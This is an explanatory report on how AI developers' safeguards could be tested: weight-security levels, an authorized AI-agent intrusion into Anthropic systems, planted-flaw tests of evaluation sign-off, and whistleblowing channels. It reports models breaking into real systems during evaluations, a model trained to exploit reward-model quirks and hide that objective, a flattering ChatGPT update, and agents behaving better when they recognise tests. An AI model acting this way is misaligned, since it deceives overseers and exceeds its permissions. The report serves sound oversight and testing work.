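OpenAI describes its main controls in the Frontier Governance Framework. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, so a copied file is useless without the key. Its access controls include approval by more than one person, which should stop a dishonest employee from opening the file alone. Detailed logs let investigators see afterwards who opened it. OpenAI also restricts outbound traffic by default where its models run, which makes it harder to send a large file out of the company. It screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly and watches for unusual activity.

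OpenAI states that it limits and monitors access to the parameters of unreleased models, but says only that it "may" monitor and log the granting of that access. A tester should find out whether it does, because investigators of a theft would need to know who granted the thief access as well as who read the file.

Anthropic gives less detail in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promises to maintain or improve its current ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls", and to publish updates in its Risk Reports. Those reports must also discuss how effective its security measures are. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry take precautions against opportunistic theft of weights, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates. It expects to keep meeting this recommendation itself but doesn't guarantee this.

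### RAND's five security levels

Whether a control is strong enough depends on who is attacking. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by their skill and resources. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each group. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should also have every security measure listed for SL1 and SL2.

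| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Testing that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Outside reviews; rewards for reporting vulnerabilities; drills to identify staff who break security rules |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Continuous penetration testing, including of buildings; a well-funded outside red team that also tests insider threats; bait for intruders |
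| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Manual and automated attempts to take the weights out; occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An active search for crucial vulnerabilities that nobody has yet reported |

In 2024 RAND believed that no developer could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the necessary technology did not exist.

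RAND defines SL3 as security under which crime syndicates and insiders will probably fail to steal the model weights, and it lists the measures it considers the minimum for that result. A company that claims SL3 could mean that it has achieved the result or only that it has adopted the measures. It could adopt every measure and still lose its weights, because the list is based on expert judgement. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about stronger attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

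The company's board should also see the worst test result, not just an average score. RAND identified 38 ways to attack weights, in nine categories that range from stolen credentials to bribery and break-ins, and warned that strength against one category doesn't make up for weakness against another. For example, a thief can take a copy of the weights that the company forgot to protect, however well it guards the others.

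### Where developers stand

In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have started on SL4, and some were much further behind. This was an informal impression from May 2025, and Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants US developers to be able to reach SL5, argues for more security. Thiergart also mentioned that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. RAND's SL2 list allows them only on servers, so any company where this happened had not finished SL2.

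Anthropic now recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for developers whose models could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. If Thiergart was right, most companies were at least one level below that in 2025.

Newer proposals focus on SL5, the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first attempt at a detailed standard for AI data centres, and IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. IFP also expects AI models to make less well-resourced attackers more dangerous. RAND defines its levels by the attackers they stop, so a company could drop from SL3 to SL2 without changing anything if criminals got better tools. A test result should therefore include its date and describe the tools the testers used.

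### What Cathedral reached at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that authorizes outsiders to look for vulnerabilities, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The agents got in through other companies' business software and reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said that Cathedral never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Anthropic's models.

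The Chinese news site Ifeng gives further details in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The systems held some business contact details and basic account records. Anthropic informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, not fully following the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. He thought the problem was serious and common, and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

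Each company had an interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic needs customers to trust it. The 12-hour figure depends on when the count began. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said that its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. That result is useful, but the share of the activity that the monitoring caught would be more useful. The two companies could have settled most of these questions by comparing their records step by step, as banks and their testers do.

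The intrusion into sales software doesn't show how well Anthropic protects its weights, because weight storage can have entirely different controls. None of the three news reports describes an attempt to get from the sales software to the weights. If Cathedral didn't try, the controls on the weights weren't tested. If it tried and failed, interpreting that result would require a record of what stopped the agents and how long they had. Anthropic could test these controls by giving authorized testers the same initial access to its business systems and recording how close they get to a decoy.

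Cathedral's results are more relevant to protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, than to protecting weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to these insights. A company can lock weights in one place, but RAND considers insights far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can give an insight away in a short conversation. Staff messages about advanced models are an obvious place to look for insights, though the ones Cathedral reached may not have contained any.

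### A test plan

Testers can use a decoy instead of the real weights. The decoy is a file with the format, size and name of a real model, but filled with random numbers. It needs the same controls as the real weights, or the test won't show how well the real weights are protected. The control team should keep the decoy in a separate storage area with identical settings, and check beforehand that anyone given permission to open it can't use that permission to open anything else. If the test needs a model that runs, the company can use one whose weights are already public, so that a leak would do no harm.

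| Control | Question | Form of exercise | Measure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Would staff find a readable copy in the wrong place? | Planted flaw: the control team leaves unencrypted decoys where weights don't belong | Share of decoys found; days taken | The decoys contain only random numbers |
| Approval by two people | Do both approvers check the request? | Live test: fabricated requests among the real ones | Share of fabricated requests approved; share of genuine requests refused | Approval opens only the decoy |
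| Removal of access | How long does a leaver keep access? | Drill with an invented employee's account | Time until the last credential stops working | The account never has access to real weights |
| Logging | Can investigators work out who did what? | Drill: a tester follows a secret list of actions, and investigators use only the logs | Share of actions found and traced to the right person or AI agent | The tester acts only on the decoy |
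| Monitoring | Does anyone notice unusual access at night? | Live test without warning | Time to the first alert, to a human response and to cutting off access | The control team watches and can stop the test |
| Restricted outbound traffic | How much of a large file gets out? | Live test with a full-size decoy | Share of the file that leaves before the transfer stops | The company controls the receiving server |
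| Staff training | Do staff report a colleague who asks for access without needing it? | Live test with a briefed employee | Share who refuse; share who report it, and how fast | Managers see totals without names |
| Limits on AI agents | Can an agent reach more than its task requires? | Drill in a copy of the agent's working environment | Number of unnecessary permissions; share of forbidden actions blocked | The copy contains no real weights or working credentials |

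The drill on leavers checks a step that the tabletop about a suspected weights leak had to take on trust.

When access requires two approvals, the company should test the approvers together as well as separately. Suppose each approver alone would approve 10% of bad requests. If they judge independently, 1% will get past both. But the second approver may check less carefully after seeing a colleague's signature. If the second approves 60% of the bad requests that the first let through, 6% will get past both. Testers can measure this effect by sending the second approver similar requests with and without the first signature.

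A perfect score may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If approvers refuse all of 40 fabricated requests, their true error rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Testers would need about 300 refusals in a row to lower that limit to 1%, and approvers might suspect a test long before then. As with the fake phishing emails at UC San Diego Health, scores from different years are comparable only if the requests are equally convincing.

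For outbound traffic, the company should compare how long a thief would need to copy the weights with how long staff would need to notice and stop the transfer. A two-terabyte file takes about 33 minutes to transfer at one gigabyte per second and more than two days at ten megabytes per second. If staff need six hours to stop the transfer, the company loses the whole file in the first case and about a tenth of it in the second. The test should cover several speeds, because a monitor that works at one may not work at another.

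RAND lists hardware-enforced limits on output speed among its SL4 measures. Some of its experts considered such limits very useful and easy to live with, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. A company could gather evidence on both points by recording how much of the decoy gets out under a given limit and how many ordinary jobs the limit delays.

### Insiders

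Insiders are difficult to stop because some already have permission to use the weights. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and RAND lists them among the attackers SL3 should stop. Tangermann notes that in October 2026 authorities arrested someone accused of bugging an OpenAI executive conference room. TechSpot identified the suspect as an OpenAI employee, and Ifeng reported a not guilty plea in November.

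Unlike RAND's SL3, the ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did not cover sophisticated insiders. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic argued that a jailbreak was a more likely danger than theft of the weights by one of the few employees capable of it. For automated AI research, its reason was that it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

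The argument about sabotage is convincing. The argument about weapons is weaker, because the number of potential thieves is a poor guide to the harm that one of them could do. If an employee put the weights online, anyone could download them, and Anthropic couldn't take them back, whereas it can fix a jailbreak. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Those leaks don't show how likely an Anthropic employee is to steal a model, and Anthropic may be right that the chance is small.

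The exclusion also makes test results harder to interpret. RAND points out that controls against insiders also help against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account or device. If a red team started with an engineer's account and reached the decoy, Anthropic could class this as an attack by a sophisticated insider, which its standard didn't have to stop, or by a criminal with a stolen password. Anthropic would have to decide which before the test, or it could use the exclusion to explain away an embarrassing result.

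RAND's list for SL4 includes occasional integrity tests of employees. For example, a company could have a stranger offer an employee a bribe and see whether the employee reports it. Such a test could damage trust between staff and the company, and one employee's refusal is little evidence of what others would do. It would be better to assume that an insider is dishonest and test what the controls would let that person do. The control team could ask a trusted employee with ordinary access to try to reach the decoy, and count how many colleagues that employee would have to deceive or persuade. If the employee can reach it without involving anyone else, the requirement for more than one person's approval isn't working.

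AI agents need the same kind of test. Thiergart urges developers to treat their models as a new type of insider. The company can test an agent hundreds of times in a copy of its working environment, which gives much more reliable estimates than a few attempts by one employee. The agent may behave better if it recognizes the test, so the company should also instruct it to attempt forbidden actions, and should count how many the controls block.

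The company should also count how many people and agents can read the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting staff use the weights through restricted software that makes copying difficult. The company would then need to count separately those who can use the model and those who can copy the weights.

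## How could the sign-off of safety evaluations be tested?

Copying a decoy file should leave a record in the logs, but a bad evaluation sign-off may leave no trace, because the same people sign the same document whether or not the results they see are complete. To test whether the signers would notice a problem, testers need to know of a problem that the signers don't know about.

### From a test result to a decision

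Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a new frontier model first goes through automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI decides in advance which score would suggest a dangerous capability. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group then makes its recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

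A falsely low score is the most dangerous error on this route because, unlike a false alarm, it may not get a second look. If no score reaches its warning level, the group may recommend no further action. OpenAI tries to avoid underestimating a model by testing a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. If someone tested the ordinary version by mistake, it would refuse the dangerous questions and score low, and the report would look reassuring. A reviewer would discover the mistake only by asking which version the testers had used.

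The group also has limited independence. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who has the final word within the group. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. This gives more people a chance to object, but a result missing from the full report will also be missing from the summary.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also promises to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. After a launch, testers could pick one of the recorded conditions, give staff fabricated evidence that it had occurred, and see whether anyone reopened the decision.

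Anthropic relies on its Risk Reports, which cover several models at once and don't appear with every release. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see a report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The board and the Trust need to give their own approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers' models already pose.

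Outside reviewers see the report later still. When Anthropic arranges a full external review, it sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether the public version hides anything important. The executives have decided by then, so the reviewers may find a serious error in the case for a model that people are already using. Anthropic hopes to move the external review before the board's review.

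METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has shown that outsiders are willing to disagree with a developer. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. But METR did not publish this review until May. Reviews can come sooner. In an earlier trial run, METR worked from drafts and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) together with Anthropic's report. However, that report mainly concerned a model that Anthropic had released months before.

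### How sign-off has gone wrong

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve such releases, but it had not reviewed this one. Kevin Roose reported the test in the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4 but confirmed it after the article appeared.

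OpenAI's directors learned of the missing approval by chance. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told the directors that the safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

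In May 2024, OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and invited staff to the launch party before it knew the results, employees told the *Washington Post* that July. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that evaluators had no time to double-check their work, and that an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's published system card rated persuasion as a medium risk, and its rules allowed it to release models with that rating. The people who approved the launch didn't have the correct result, though it might not have changed their decision.

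OpenAI described the third case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. Before the release, the automated evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could have supported them. It gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block launches over such behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative.

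In Anthropic's case, no one received a warning. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

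The gap was still open when Anthropic's executives approved the February Risk Report. Anthropic has since conceded that the report did not consider these platforms as a source of risk, and has changed the report's rating from "very low" to "low". It searched the old conversations, found no clearly concerning misuse, and thinks the gap very probably did no harm. But it also now thinks it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about. METR could hardly have caught this omission, since it had reviewed the section on automated research.

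Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) cites further examples from the August report. Anthropic had misconfigured the filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. It had also repeatedly let the system that grades a model's answers during training see the model's private reasoning. This can teach a model to hide its intentions, which weakens any safety case that relies on reading that reasoning. More than once, Anthropic believed it had fixed nearly every leak and then found another.

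Even the conditions of a test can differ from what the evaluators believe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during evaluations because an outside supplier's test environment mistakenly gave them internet access. The earliest took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that Anthropic began checking its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

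A company would need several kinds of test to cover all these cases. The Indian release bypassed the reviewers, so testing the reviewers harder would not have prevented it. An engineer could try to release a harmless model to a few users without an approval, and testers could record who or what stops it. A wargame would be a better test for decisions like the sycophancy one, with executives receiving excellent numbers and a vague warning from an expert they respect. A company can plant flaws to test for rushed evaluators and incomplete reports.

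### How to plant a flaw

A control team could test sign-off with a planted flaw, an error deliberately put into a process to see whether anyone catches it. The team could alter a copy of an evaluation report and send it through the usual review.

| Where the flaw goes in | Planted flaw | How a reviewer could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the test | The score comes from a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests | Ask for the settings, or read some of the model's answers |
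| Setting up the test | A supposedly isolated environment can reach a dummy outside server | Check the connections instead of relying on the supplier's description |
| Writing the report | The worst of six runs is missing | Compare the report with the log of all runs |
| Describing the safeguards | A group of users whose traffic skips a filter is missing | Ask for a list of everyone who can use the model |
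| Summarizing for executives | An expert's doubts appear in the full report but not in the summary | Read the full report, or call the expert |

The control team should write down in advance what counts as a catch. A question that would expose the missing run should count, but a comment that the evidence "feels thin" shouldn't. The team also needs to send reviewers some reports without planted flaws. Otherwise, a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

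Anthropic already has a process that would suit this method. Before training a model, it checks the training tasks for loopholes that would reward cheating. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that these checks found many problems and missed others, but that the company has not measured how effective they are. It could add 50 tasks with known loopholes to the thousands it checks, and count how many of the 50 the checks find. Before training, the control team would remove any that the checks missed, so the test would not affect the model.

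### What planted flaws have found elsewhere

Medical journals have tested their peer reviewers by planting errors in papers. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors inserted. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors (29%) in the first paper. Training made little difference.

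For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious paper full of errors to an emergency medicine journal's reviewers. Of about 200 who replied, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Most still recommended rejecting the paper. Some reviewers may stop looking once they find enough to reject a paper, so the share of errors they report can understate how well they protect the journal. A developer running a similar test should therefore record the reviewers' verdict as well as the flaws they find.

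Journal reviewers are usually unpaid, work alone and can't inspect the data. A developer's reviewers can question the evaluators and rerun a test, so they may do much better. But they also work for the company that wants to release the model, a conflict of interest the journal reviewers didn't have.

Forensic laboratories have shown that testers can hide planted cases in ordinary work for years. Quality staff at Houston's forensic laboratory prepare false cases and submit them as if they came from the police. From 2015 to 2018, they submitted 973 samples in six fields, including toxicology, fingerprints and firearms. Analysts completed 901 and recognized only 51 as tests, as Hundl and colleagues reported in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2020).

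A later study, *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman et al., 2022), found no false matches or false exclusions in 51 planted cases in Houston, but the examiners called about 40% of their comparisons inconclusive. Whether this is a good result depends on how often the evidence would have allowed a firm answer. Reviewers at an AI developer could likewise avoid mistakes by always asking for more testing, so the control team should decide beforehand how to score that response.

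An older study of drug-testing laboratories suggests how much secrecy can matter. In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone had methadone clinics send prepared urine samples to 13 laboratories as if they came from patients. The laboratories missed anywhere from none to all of the samples containing cocaine. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care over samples they knew to be tests.

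### A flaw hidden inside a model

The nearest published example from an AI company is an auditing game in which researchers put the flaw in the model instead of the paperwork. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic describe it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Language models are often trained using a reward model, a separate program that scores their answers. The researchers taught a language model about dozens of invented quirks in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit these quirks even when this made its answers worse. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

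Four teams then had three days to investigate. They knew the model had a worrying objective but not what it was. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

This result supports giving external reviewers more than a finished report, though one team's failure is weak evidence of how much the extra access helped. The game is easier than real sign-off in one respect, because the teams knew there was something to find, while a reviewer nine days before a launch may expect to find nothing.

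Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. In 2025, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents did so in 42%. Today's models may do far better. Using agents lets a company repeat the game hundreds of times, which it can't do with its own experts.

AI also reviews the reports. For the August Risk Report, Anthropic gave one of its models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web reported that the review took 24 minutes. The model criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic published the criticism and conceded that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing in more detail. The model's comments were useful, but they don't show how much it missed. Anthropic could measure that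 by giving the model hundreds of drafts with planted flaws. The control team would have to keep its list of the flaws where the model couldn't access it.

### How many flaws are enough?

If reviewers catch a fraction *p* of all flaws and the flaws are independent, the chance that they catch all *n* planted flaws is *pⁿ*. After a perfect score, testers can rule out any catch rate that would have produced such a score less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate they can't rule out, known as the 95% lower bound, is 0.05^(1/*n*).

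| Planted flaws, all caught | 95% lower bound on the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Reviewers who catch all ten planted flaws might still miss a quarter of all flaws. If they catch only nine, the lower bound on their catch rate falls to 61%. To show a catch rate of at least 95%, they would need to catch 59 in a row, or 92 out of 93. A developer that planted two flaws a month would need about two and a half years to reach 59, and by then it would have different models and probably different reviewers.

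Exposing a bad process takes far fewer flaws. If a developer's reviewers performed like those at the *BMJ*, they would miss about seven of the first ten flaws, which would be enough to show the problem without a formula.

The calculation assumes that catching one flaw is independent of catching another. Suppose half of a company's reviews are careful and catch every flaw, while the other half are rushed and catch 50%. The overall catch rate is 75%. If testers spread ten flaws across ten reports, the reviewers have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. If testers put all ten in one report, the chance is about 50%, because the result depends almost entirely on whether that report gets a careful review. Testers should therefore put the flaws in different reports, including some that arrive close to a deadline.

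The planted flaws must also resemble real ones. Reviewers who catch 59 arithmetic mistakes may still fail to notice that a group of users is missing. The company's own past failures are the best source of realistic flaws, but a control team can't plant a kind of flaw it hasn't thought of. Before April 2026, Anthropic's staff would probably not have planted a flaw involving contractor platforms.

A control team that plants flaws much more often than real ones occur may make reviewers unusually alert, and so overestimate how well they perform the rest of the time. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Planting flaws often could still be worthwhile as a way of keeping reviewers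 alert.

### Objections to planting flaws

The most serious objection to planting a false result is that it could affect a real release. Someone might copy the planted score into another document before the control team removed it, and an executive might remember the false number even after hearing the correction. The safest option is to use reports on models the company has already retired or decided not to release. However, reviewers may recognize an old report, and they will feel less pressure than they would before a real launch.

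If the company uses a live report, the control team should keep a sealed copy of the original, reveal every planted flaw before anyone makes the final decision, and have someone outside the review compare the corrected report with the original. No flaw may reach the published version, since California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because the flaws must be revealed before the final decision, the company can't use a live report to test that decision. To learn whether the chief executive would delay a launch, the company would have to run a wargame, which is less realistic.

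Staff could also mistake a real problem for a planted one. An evaluator who sees an alarming score might assume it is another test and wait for the control team to explain. The company can require staff to treat every flaw as real until the control team confirms it was planted, and can require the team to answer within an hour when staff ask. Staff may still respond less urgently after repeated false alarms.

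Planted flaws also take up time that reviewers need for real ones. If each takes two hours to investigate, 59 would take 118 hours of expert work, which is hard to justify in a week like the one before GPT-4o's launch. A company could plant most of its flaws in routine checks by junior staff and AI systems, and reserve a few for senior reviewers. It would then have a good estimate of how reliable the routine checks are, but only a rough one for the senior reviewers, whose judgement matters most.

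Finally, staff may resent being deceived, especially if a planted flaw appears under a colleague's name. The company can announce the programme without giving dates, get the consent of the evaluator whose report it alters, and keep individual scores from managers who decide on pay and promotion. The Houston laboratory has run its programme for years, which suggests that professionals can accept such tests as part of the job. But its analysts seldom have to tell an employer that a product worth billions of dollars isn't ready. If evaluators suspect that management uses planted flaws to identify troublemakers, they may be less willing to report real ones.

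## Can a whistleblowing channel be tested without a real whistleblower?

A company can learn something about its whistleblowing channel by submitting a few test reports and following what happens to them. If nobody uses the channel, staff may have nothing to report, or they may distrust the people who would read their reports. An evaluator who thinks executives approved a model on incomplete evidence can use the channel, but can also argue with a manager, keep quiet or resign.

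### How reports travel at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's published channel handles suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.4 of the policy, staff can report anonymously or by name and choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and update the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it could not substantiate.

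In February 2026 Anthropic gave staff an expanded version of the channel's detailed rules, and it published that version in March. According to Anthropic's log of policy updates, the new rules added reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach. The informal option is useful because an employee may notice something odd without knowing whether it breaks the policy.

The channel's scope is narrow, however. When Anthropic published the first version, AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, pointed out that other misconduct fell under separate, unpublished policies. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for thousands of employers.

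OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers more subjects but divides them into two categories. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, or endangering people at work. OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct, aims to acknowledge them within two business days, and promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. An AI Safety Concern is a worry that OpenAI's technology could cause harm, for example because its safeguards are too weak. Staff can raise either kind anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI opened in April 2024.

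OpenAI's Compliance team reviews safety concerns with relevant experts, but OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation. The team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, Compliance can close the case. Otherwise the case can go to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. OpenAI lists its two-day and 30-day targets only for misconduct reports. For a safety concern, it promises to tell the person who raised it when the review is over.

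The boundary between misconduct and a safety concern is unclear. An intentional violation of an AI safety policy is misconduct, but OpenAI also gives noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. An employee who discovers that a required evaluation never took place may not know whether someone skipped it on purpose. Two members of the Compliance team could therefore route the same report differently.

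### Other developers and the legal minimum

In January 2026, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. It listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as not having published theirs. AIWI's *AI Companies*, which compared six companies before Anthropic published its policy, also lists Mistral. None of the six published results, such as how many reports it received or how many of the people who made them later left.

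In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, scored eight developers' whistleblowing policies. *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an average of 4.9, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7, on criteria where the best policies earned 10. Meta averaged 2.2, xAI 1.0 and Alibaba 0.5, while DeepSeek and Z.ai got zero. The scores predate both Anthropic's published policy and OpenAI's revised one. They also depend partly on what companies chose to disclose. In the survey behind the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, and Z.ai preferred not to answer.

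California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let covered employees, whose work involves the most serious safety risks, raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and forbids retaliation. AIWI lists four further duties: to update the reporter every month during an investigation, report to the company's officers and directors every quarter, remind staff of their rights every year, and have a separate route for allegations against senior leaders. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly promise any of these four, though OpenAI may do them anyway.

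An EU directive requires organizations with 50 or more staff to have an internal reporting channel and a policy to protect whistleblowers, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. Since November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office has also run its own channel, so employees can report breaches of the AI Act without going through their company.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still a proposal in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to strengthen the current bills. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but training a dangerous model may be legal. The federal Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report financial wrongdoing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Supreme Court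 has ruled that it does not cover those who report only to their employer.

### Do staff know and trust the channels?

The evidence from inside AI companies is weak. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and concluded that a large share did not know or understand their company's channel, but it does not say how many people it interviewed. One insider found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had attended training on whistleblowing. If so, the training could discourage people from reporting.

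AIWI and Coventry University have designed a larger survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI does not plan to compare companies. These choices protect respondents, but they mean the survey can't show whether a particular company's channel works. People with a grievance may also be more likely to take part.

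*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study which found that AI workers with safety concerns stay silent in meetings because they fear for their reputations. This finding is a good reason to have a confidential channel, but it doesn't show whether those workers would use one.

A company that surveys its own staff may get overly favourable answers. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) studied a consulting firm where employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same subjects with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, the employee gave a favourable rating and then voiced a substantial concern. The study covers one firm in another industry, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't treat a high trust score as proof that staff would report a problem.

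### Test inquiries to corporate hotlines

The best evidence on whether channels work comes from a study in which Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School sent invented inquiries to large US companies in many industries. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes 2020) reports the results. An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes 2018), describes the procedure in detail.

Soltes drew a random sample of 250 companies and looked up their hotlines, usually in their published codes of conduct. Soltes tested phone lines by calling, asking to make an anonymous report and, once the person who answered agreed, promising to call back later, and tested websites by following the links. At 49 companies (20%), at least one channel had an obstacle. Soltes could not test another 19 companies, in some cases because only employees could see the contact details.

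Of the 53 obstacles, 43 were on websites. The most common was a link to the general page of a hotline provider, with no way to reach the company's own form. Other links led to broken pages. Four email addresses bounced messages, and two phone lines were dead. One company's "anonymous" address accepted messages only from company email accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone said it was the wrong number, then called back using caller ID to admit it was the right one.

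Outside providers ran nearly all of the web forms, and NAVEX and one competitor ran about 90%, so using an established provider doesn't guarantee that staff can reach the form. Companies that seemed to have stronger financial controls were more likely to have an obstacle, perhaps because so few people used their hotlines that nobody noticed it.

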